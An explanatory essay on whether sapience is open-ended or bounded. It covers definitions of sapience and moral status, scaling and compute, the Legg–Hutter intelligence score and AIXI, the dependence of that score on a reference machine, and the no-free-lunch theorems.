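# Is Sapience Open-Ended or Bounded? Size, Trade-offs and the Limits of Intelligence

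## What the question asks and what sapience means

Sapience is the kind of higher intelligence humans have, meaning the ability to reason, to know something about oneself and to judge what to do. Carl Linnaeus named *Homo sapiens* for it. There are two competing views of its nature. On the open-ended view, many kinds of algorithm can be sapient and their intelligence has no relevant upper limit. On the bounded view, sapience arises only under certain conditions, and gains in it bring losses elsewhere or eventually stop.

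The question has become practical. Developers have increased the computation in the largest AI training runs about fourfold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. If sapience is open-ended and size produces it, continuing this growth should eventually lead to minds that surpass the human mind. If it is bounded, further gains will at some point become harder to achieve or stop.

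### Sapience, sentience and narrow skill

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) describe sapience as "a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence", such as self-awareness and being an agent that responds to reasons. They contrast it with sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. *Animal sentience*, a 2022 survey, distinguishes a broad sense of sentience, which covers any subjective experience, from a narrow sense, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad.

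A mouse can suffer without being able to weigh reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a mind that weighs reasons but feels nothing is also conceivable, though they add that whether it is really possible depends on unsettled questions in metaphysics. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), however, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter states a personal belief that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious. If so, any sufficiently sapient mind would also be sentient, but the two words would still mean different things.

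What counts as sapience has also changed over time. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, interviewed in Freethink's *If we want artificial “superintelligence,” it may need to feel pain*, traces the modern discussion to Herbert Feigl, who in the 1950s distinguished sentience, sapience and selfhood as three layers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead include self-awareness in sapience. Under their definition, experiments on AI models' self-knowledge bear directly on whether those models are sapient.

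Sapience is different from skill at one task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does, while a human can learn to build both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used these cases in 2011 to argue that the AI of the time lacked generality. Their argument applies less well to current AI agents, which couple a language-predicting network with memory, planning and software tools. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes these agents as highly competent reasoners across a wide range of domains. Researchers such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis still disagree about whether any mind, including the human one, is fully general.

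A system can do well at many tasks and still judge badly which of them are worth doing. George Mobus, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Tacoma, starts from that gap. Mobus, in *The Components of Sapience Explained*, uses "cleverness" for intelligence plus creativity, and "sapience" for whatever guides cleverness. It has four components:

- **Judgement** draws on tacit knowledge, the background models of the world that a person builds up from experience and does not consciously consult. It supplies an intuition that steers a decision. It also works on its own results: a sapient person notices that an earlier judgement failed, and revises the model behind it.
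- **Moral sentiment** covers fairness, empathy and care for others, along with the ability to hold back an impulse such as revenge for long enough to think.
- **Systems perspective** is the grasp of things as parts within larger wholes. It prompts a person to ask how something works inside and also what surrounds it.
- **Strategic perspective** is the ability to copy one's model of the world, change something in the copy and run it forward to see what would follow. In sapient people the run extends over generations and takes in the interests of many others.

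Mobus does not consider strategic thinking alone enough for sapience, since a schemer who plans to hold power by threats has plenty of it. He uses nuclear weapons to illustrate a species whose cleverness exceeds its sapience.

Mobus assembled this model from research on wisdom and on the brain and offers it as a source of hypotheses. It includes no test for scoring a person or a machine. Both his definition and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's include reasoning, self-knowledge and judgement about what to do. The moral component is the most contestable because only Mobus includes it. A ruthless planner with good self-knowledge could be fully sapient by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's definition and deficient by Mobus's. Including care for others in the definition makes it harder for size alone to produce sapience, even before any evidence is considered.

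### Why moral status depends on the answer

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest degree as full moral status. It is almost always wrong to kill or experiment on a being with this status, even to benefit several other people. According to some theories, beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status. Immanuel Kant thought the decisive capacity was autonomy, the power to set ends by practical reasoning, and later writers have proposed self-awareness. Both are elements of sapience. A standard objection to these theories is that human infants lack such capacities.

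Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that a sentient AI system, one that could feel pain, would have some moral status, as a mouse does, and that one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have full status. They add that what a system is made of makes no moral difference if function and experience are the same. The harder case is a machine that is sapient but not sentient. Because of this case, Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, asks whether sentience is necessary for moral standing or merely sufficient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it is unnecessary for personhood. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person needs the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they find that neither requires sentience. They concede that a critic could defensibly reject Rawls's criterion by holding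 that only suffering matters.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that cognitive sophistication comes in degrees, so a theory that bases moral status on it must justify how much is enough. On a threshold theory, everyone above the threshold has equal status, so a mind far more sapient than any human gains no extra status. On a scalar theory, status keeps rising with capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward result that more intelligent people would then have a stronger claim to their lives. This problem would stay modest if sapience had a ceiling a little above the human level, but without a ceiling, a scalar theory could rank all humans far below some machines.

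### Three claims and their denials

The open-ended view combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for all.

| Claim | Open-ended view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds | Systems of many designs and materials can be sapient. | Only systems that meet particular conditions can be sapient. |
| Size is enough | A system becomes sapient once it is large enough, whatever else is true of it (the critical-mass theory). | Size alone does not produce sapience. |
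| No ceiling | Sapience can grow with no limit that matters. | Gains come at a cost, or they stop. |

Actual positions combine views from different columns. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that many kinds of system could be persons, but they doubt that the necessary powers will emerge spontaneously in future models. They expect such powers, if they appear at all, to come from deliberate choices in design and training. The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which asked whether a digital computer with adequate storage, suitable speed and an appropriate program could pass for a human in written conversation. Storage and speed are matters of size, and the program is a separate requirement, although the critical-mass theory's image of an atomic pile also comes from this article.

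Hutter combines the claims in another way. He holds that software minds are possible, but that more computing power improves decisions only where the algorithm uses it well. He also uses a formal measure of intelligence that has a maximum, though he doubts that humans are anywhere near it. A ceiling can therefore exist but be too distant to matter, so the open-ended view requires only that there be no *relevant* ceiling. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, describe four routes beyond human-level AI: larger systems, new methods, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Someone could also hold that only living brains are sapient and that their sapience would keep increasing with size.

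The claims are not fully independent. If size were enough to make any system sapient, then systems of many kinds could become sapient by growing. This does not follow if size is enough only within one family, such as brains or neural networks. And even if systems of many kinds could be sapient, it would not follow that size is enough.

### Algorithms, networks and compute

An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules for getting from an input to an output. Turing explained the idea through a human clerk who follows a book of rules, may not depart from it and has unlimited paper. A digital computer keeps both the rules and its calculations in a store. One part of the machine carries out single operations, such as an addition, and another keeps them in the right order. Some rules are conditional. For example, a rule may send the machine to a particular instruction if a certain position in the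 store contains zero, and otherwise let it carry on to the next. A short program can therefore repeat its steps until some condition is met.

Since the rules are themselves stored information, new rules turn the same hardware into a different machine. A universal Turing machine is the idealised case. It has unlimited storage and, given a description of any other computing machine, reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. Turing used Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that was to work with wheels and cards, to argue that electricity cannot matter in principle. The Engine would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's day, but all digital computers are in a sense equivalent.

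Universality supports the claim about many kinds only if computation is what makes a mind sapient. Hutter assumes this outright, as part of the thesis that a Turing machine could calculate everything in nature. A defender of the bounded view can accept all of Turing's mathematics but reject that premise. Universality also sets no limit on how long a calculation may take, so one that would outlast the universe is still computable.

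The claim about size usually concerns neural networks, the algorithms behind present AI systems. A neural network consists of many simple units, commonly arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights and similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training sets their values automatically. The network makes predictions on examples, a formula measures the error, and a procedure shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats many times.

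Loss is a model's average error. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and its loss on one prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1, a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Loss measures only prediction, so further argument is needed to show that a model with lower loss reasons better, and still more to show that it is more sapient.

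Compute means the number of arithmetic operations. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Developers also use compute for post-training, which refines a model through further examples and rewards, and for letting the finished system work longer on a question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar credit much of the recent progress to growth in all of these. "Bigger" can therefore refer to any of them, and a result about parameters need not hold for data or working time.

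Performance depends on methods as well as compute. Genewein and colleagues report that better methods have cut the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition network by a factor of about three each year. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or roughly 59,000. Two systems with equal training compute can therefore differ enormously in ability, which counts against the view that size alone determines it.

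### Trade-offs and ceilings

The bounded view denies limitless growth on the basis of two different ideas, trade-offs and ceilings. In a trade-off, improving one ability worsens another or brings some other disadvantage. A ceiling is a level that a given kind of system cannot pass. Hutter's example is tic-tac-toe, which has a perfect strategy that no mind can improve on. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but this is computationally infeasible, so players can approach the ceiling without reaching it. Neither ceiling results from a trade-off with another ability.

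Biologists have studied trade-offs in detail. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* lists examples such as speed against endurance in lizards and growth against shell strength in snails. A design is Pareto optimal if no other possible design does at least as well at every task and better at one or more. These designs form the Pareto front. According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, a bacterial strain below the front can still improve in several respects at once, while chemistry and physics forbid the combinations of traits beyond it.

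Suppose a machine has 10 units of hardware to divide between memory and speed. It can have 5 of each, or 7 and 3, but more of one always means less of the other. With 20 units, it can have 10 of each, more than either earlier version had. The trade-off holds at every budget, and there is a ceiling only if something caps the budget. A machine that left half its hardware idle could gain both memory and speed by using it, so the fact that two abilities rise together does not prove that there is no trade-off between them.

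It also matters what causes the limit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, one two-millionth of the speed of light. In a thousandth of a second, such a signal travels 15 centimetres, about the length of a human brain, while light travels 300 kilometres. Signal delay therefore becomes a problem for brains at a much smaller size than for machines with near-light-speed signals. They conclude that a brain a million times faster than ours, which would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds, should be physically possible without shrinking it or rewriting its software. It is less clear how much this speed would add to sapience because, as Hutter observes, humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

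Other limits come from a particular design. Mobus describes mental shortcuts in which the brain matches what it sees to a stored typical case, which is quick and often wrong. A different design might be both quicker and more accurate, but any finite mind with a deadline can complete only so many steps in time and has to leave something out. If the bounded view is meant to cover every possible mind, it needs general limits like that one, or limits like the speed of light, because slow nerve fibres and crude shortcuts would show only that brains are bounded.

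## Scoring intelligence over all tasks, and the maximum score

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends partly on how one measures it, and the best-known general measure does have one. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condenses them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that phrase into a formula, which other researchers call the Legg–Hutter score.

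The score depends only on results, so a brain, a program and a person pressing buttons can all be scored. This fits the claim that many kinds of system can be intelligent. The goals are also given in advance, so an agent could score very highly without any view about which goals are worth pursuing. The score therefore measures general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across many tasks, which is only part of sapience.

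### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

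The score adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the score.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
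- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

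There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

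The formula must also specify how much the distant future counts. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn has about 90 after 100 turns. One that explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn has only 36, but after 1,000 turns it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing between these agents by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. How fast rewards shrink is then part of each environment's definition.

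### A worked example

The total rewards in two of Legg and Hutter's environments are simple enough to calculate by hand. In the first, the agent earns 2^(−*k*) on turn *k* if it changes its action from the previous turn. An agent that always switches earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The second is a playground slide. On turn *k*, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−*k*−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on the turn after a climb earns 2^(−*k*). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/3.

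The example below assumes that chess is the only other environment. It compares a modest learner with a chess specialist that repeats a single action everywhere else, and the complexities are invented.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Slide | 6 | 1/64 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 14 | 1/16,384 | 0 | 1 |

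The learner scores 1/32 + 1/192, or about 0.036. The specialist scores 1/1,024 + 1/16,384, or about 0.001. The learner's score is about 35 times higher, although it cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a crude agent that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

They also describe a series of increasingly flexible agents: one acts at random, one remembers a single step, one remembers two, and one also plans two steps ahead. The score generally rises from each agent to the next. They concede that such rankings are usually hard to establish for more complex agents. They do not know where a human would rank, and suggest that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind, since much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

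### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect agent. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each the weight 2^(−K).
2. It updates the weights on everything it has seen so far. A hypothesis that gave the actual observations a low probability loses weight, and one that ruled them out disappears.
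3. It considers every possible course of future actions and observations, averages the rewards over the surviving hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose one 4-bit hypothesis predicts reward for switching and one 6-bit hypothesis predicts reward for repeating. AIXI first treats the 4-bit hypothesis as four times as likely. If it switches and gets no reward, it rules out that hypothesis and starts repeating. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops when it is sure enough.

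AIXI has the maximum score almost by definition. The Legg–Hutter score is the reward an agent can expect when its environment is drawn at random according to the weights, and AIXI picks the actions that maximise that expected reward. No other agent can have a higher average, though many can do better in a particular environment. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by an untrained AIXI, because it would lack the knowledge of roads that Google's self-driving system started with. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually score higher as the set becomes broader.

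No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. To be sure it had found the shortest description, it would have to rule out every shorter program, including some that run forever without any sign of whether they will produce the right output. Even if K were known, examining every possible future would take far too long. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though no one can tell in general when it has settled. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls AIXI's actions limit-computable.

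Programs can still come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a lookup table that lists AIXI's actions for its first *k* turns. If *k* is large enough, the remaining turns hardly affect the total score. The proof shows that such tables exist but gives no practical way to fill one in. Some algorithms approach AIXI by brute force, but Genewein and colleagues note that they would need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in score.

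AIXI is also modeled as separate from the world it acts in. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses cannot include a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like themselves.

### Does a maximum score mean a limit?

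Hutter asks whether such a maximum would prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He starts with tic-tac-toe, where players reach the ceiling, and chess, where they only approach it. He thinks the universe might have just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. AIXI's score is the equivalent, for the world as a whole, of perfect play in a game.

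He then asks what happens if the scale changes. Let *I* be a chess program's intelligence, with a maximum of 1 for perfect play, and suppose the best program at time *t* has *I* = *t*, so that progress is steady and reaches the maximum at time 1. If we score programs by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, a program at 0.5 gets 2, one at 0.9 gets 10, and one at 0.999 gets 1,000. The new score grows without bound as *t* approaches 1, which is a mathematical singularity, even though the programs and their games are the same.

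Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at *t* + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at *t*. But he weakens this intuition by observing that, in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which agent survives or holds power, much as split seconds decide a race. He also cannot rule out that humans are already near the top, since behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's actual goals.

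Rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the agents, and the order alone determines whether there is a best one. People can build a best possible tic-tac-toe player, but no program is the best under Legg and Hutter's formula, because every program scores below AIXI and another program always comes closer. This supports the open-ended view in a weak sense, since the improvement from one program to a better one may be too small to notice.

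In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out when a change of scale matters. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI progress is exponential means little without a stated scale.

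Some conclusions stay the same when the measure changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so either can be used to tell whether progress will pass every finite level by some date. *I* and 1/(1 − *I*) are not similar, because *I* never exceeds 1, while 1/(1 − *I*) grows without bound as *I* approaches 1.

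Reliability is a practical example. A system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90 per cent reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9 per cent reliable. If the average time between failures went to infinity, reliability would only reach 100 per cent. Ord compares this to an infinity in an early description of the geometry at the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He gives the same warning about the time horizons published by the AI evaluator METR, which track how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI model can complete. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Anyone who calls intelligence unlimited therefore needs to name a measure and give a reason to think it captures intelligence. Ord separately lists ceilings that could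 stop the growth itself.

### Strong predictors must be complex

AIXI has a short definition, so one might hope that a single simple algorithm could reach any level of intelligence given enough computing power. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, tested this idea on a basic task, predicting the next symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s generated by a program. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

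Every predictor fails completely on at least one sequence. We can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, writing down the opposite of the symbol it predicts. A predictor that always predicts 0 fails on 1, 1, 1, 1. One that starts with 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the last symbol fails on 1, 0, 1, 0. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

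A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must therefore contain about *n* bits itself. If it were much simpler, there would be a sequence of complexity below *n* bits that it could not learn. Legg extends the result to agents that act for rewards, because choosing well requires predicting what will follow. A short program therefore cannot become a universal predictor through more computing time alone.

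Extra size is not enough either. Legg shows that a predictor of roughly *n* bits can learn to predict every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits, but the one he constructs stores a specific fact, the number of those programs that generate endless sequences. Adding random bits to a program would make it longer without improving its predictions. The theorem thus shows that complexity is necessary for this kind of generality, which is a weaker claim than the critical-mass theory's claim that size is enough. It is not evidence against large neural networks, since the parameters they acquire in training are part of the program that makes the predictions.

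But Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. It runs all programs up to *n* bits long for 2^(*n*+1) steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first one that matches the data. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore ones that almost nothing could generate in practice. If the regularities of the real world are quick to compute, as seems likely for most of them, a simple algorithm with adjustable computing power is possible in principle. But after 50 symbols, this method could need about 2¹⁰², or 5 × 10³⁰, steps to predict the next one.

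Legg adds that beyond some value of *n*, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity. He puts this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices. Such programs exist and someone might build one, but they would have to find it by experiment.

### The score depends on a choice of computer

K is the length of the shortest program on a particular reference machine, and different machines give different lengths. This hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed-length translation program, so changing machines changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for agents that act.

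Their main device is a reference machine that favours a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen rule, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. An AIXI that starts with this bias follows the rule as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because it never breaks the rule. If the rule is to predict every third symbol correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI gets a third of the available reward, less than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

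Someone can also rig the score by choosing a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any program there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible, and that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a machine other than its own. In the worked example, suppose chess takes 2 bits to describe on a different machine, switching takes 10 and the slide takes 12. The specialist then scores about 0.25, more than 400 times the learner's score of about 0.0006.

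Pareto optimality, applied to environments instead of tasks, does not help either. Every agent, even the most foolish, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, because some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. Every improvement therefore means worse performance in some environment, as in the no-free-lunch theorem about averages over all problems. That environment may be one that nobody will ever encounter, so the result is poor evidence for the trade-offs that the bounded view depends on.

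Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected little effect among simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One attempt looked for machines that all other machines can imitate easily, but the problem had no solution. Another approach is to require a short translation program between the reference machine and some standard machine, but someone must still choose the standard machine.

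Genewein and colleagues reply that translating programs between reference machines adds only a fixed length, which many theorists take to make the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit. They accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The fixed length is a weak answer, because it also holds in Leike and Hutter's examples, where AIXI still fails. Broad data is a better remedy, since records of what happened to others could correct a fear that an agent would never test for itself. But the score would still depend on the reference machine as much as before, because broad data changes only the agent.

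Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, openly chooses language models as reference machines, so that "simple" means easy to express given human culture. One example is a list that begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The pattern, Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, is short to describe in English but needs a very long program on a bare Turing machine. He measures difficulty in bits, adding the length of the pattern's description to the logarithm of the time needed to run it, so ten more bits mean about 1,000 times as much search.

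He gave the test to twelve language models. Their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79), and their abilities agreed fairly well with an independent index (+0.76). A reference model with only 14 billion parameters could certify problems too hard for the strongest model tested, over a range of about 190 bits. The scale has no upper end, and its unit has a definite meaning in search effort. However, the test measures only the ability to find patterns, and the results depend on the reference model's knowledge.

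### A bound that includes the hardware

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) sees Leike and Hutter's result as a symptom of a deeper mistake, which is to treat intelligence as a property of software when what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He compares this mistake to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body. In his view, a claim that a program is optimal is subjective, because the same program would behave differently under a different interpreter.

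Bennett therefore describes the mind as part of its environment. A body or a computer can register only a finite set of facts about the world, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of situations and the correct responses to them, and a policy is a rule that narrows down the responses. Among the policies that fit past examples, he recommends the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possible cases. The rule "double any number" is weaker in this sense than a list of three doublings, and it also works on new numbers. Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy has the best chance of working on new ones.

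This gives Bennett an upper bound on intelligence for a task, reached by a system that uses the vocabulary allowing the weakest correct policies and chooses the weakest of those policies. Reaching the bound in general would take an unrestricted vocabulary, which no finite machine has. A very large vocabulary could also make tasks too slow to solve. He concludes that human-level AI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

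Bennett's bound avoids Legg and Hutter's arbitrary choice of a reference machine, but it requires another arbitrary choice, the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that the environment doesn't favour any goal, but the tasks that people and machines actually face are far from a uniform sample. His conclusion about safety also goes further than the mathematics, which gives no figure for how far above humans the bound lies. A machine with a richer vocabulary could have a higher bound than a brain, and a later machine could have a higher one still.

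## Whether any mind can be general

The best-known mathematical argument against general intelligence also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved that an algorithm that does unusually well on some problems must do correspondingly badly on others. This seems to rule out a mind that is good at everything. Turing's work suggests that such a mind is possible, since a machine that can run any program can in principle do whatever any other machine can. Both results are correct, and the dispute is about how they apply to real minds.

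### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a theorem about search, such as looking for the best design among a finite number of candidates. A search method tries one candidate after another, never repeating any, and learns how good each one is. All methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the candidates. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. Opening the doors in the order 1, 2, 3 takes one, two or three tries, depending on where the prize is, so the average is two. Every other order also averages two.

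Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem about learning. For example, a learner might know which mushrooms in a sample are edible and have to answer yes or no for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. The table compares a predictor that predicts yes every time with one that predicts yes, no, yes.

| Correct answers | "Yes, yes, yes" gets right | "Yes, no, yes" gets right |
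|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| Yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no, yes | 2 | 3 |
| Yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| No, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| No, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| No, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Every other predictor also averages 1.5. Each mushroom is edible in four of the eight rows and inedible in the other four, so any answer is right in half the rows, whether the learner studied the known mushrooms carefully or tossed a coin.

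The theorem depends on treating all eight rows as equally likely, whatever the learner has seen before. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. Suppose instead that having seen a hundred edible mushrooms of the same species gives the first row a probability of one half, and the other seven rows share the rest equally. "Yes, yes, yes" now averages about 2.14 correct answers and "no, no, no" about 0.86.

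The search theorem depends just as heavily on its assumptions. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of problems exactly when the problems are equally likely and the set includes every reshuffling of values among the candidates. If the prize is never behind door 3, the set is incomplete, and the order 1, 2, 3 averages 1.5 tries while 3, 1, 2 averages 2.5. Igel and Toussaint report that almost none of the possible sets of problems meet the condition, and that the sets people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

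### Structure in the real world

Data about the real world are far more regular than the theorem assumes. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure this regularity by compression. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in image and tabular datasets, then counted the bits needed to store each compressed network and corrections for its errors. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. This would be extraordinarily unlikely if the labels were random, because at most one in 1,024 random strings of a given length has a description even 11 bits shorter than itself.

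A general learner also needs different subjects to have some structure in common. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned to predict new cases, and a mathematical guarantee based on the simplicity of what they had learned accounted for most of their success. The networks' preference for simple patterns was therefore useful well beyond vision.

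Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm beats chance on average if simpler problems are more likely, though they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They get better results from a method that chooses the simplest rule consistent with the examples, which a computer can only approximate. Even this method needs representative examples. For instance, suppose each of the 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s is labelled with its first digit. A learner that has seen only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. If a coin toss for each string decides whether the learner sees it, the learner will very probably find the right rule.

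The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that no one can prove that past regularities will continue. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website on these theorems, describes Wolpert's learning theorem as a formal version of Hume's problem that casts doubt on all of science. The theorem is therefore as much an objection to physics as to general intelligence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the world is massively structured, and that our own experience of learning contradicts the idea that general learning is futile. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, conclude more modestly that beating random search requires knowledge of the problem. A preference for simple patterns is such knowledge, and it applies to a great many problems.

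### The argument from universal computation

The case for generality starts from Turing's universal machine. If thinking is computation, this machine could run a program for every skill a mind could have. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could also work through any such program by hand, so a brain is universal in the same sense. A human could therefore, in principle, do whatever any other mind can do.

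However, running a program is much easier than finding one. Legg's proof that every predictor fails on some computable sequence also applies to a universal computer that starts with a fixed learning program and works alone. The computer could run a program that predicts the sequence correctly, but it might never find that program. Universality therefore guarantees that a machine can have any computable skill once someone supplies the right program, but not that it can learn the skill from data.

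David Deutsch, a physicist and founder of quantum computing, holds that humans are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being can. He argues in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, that the brain's hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and that technology could overcome both limits. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

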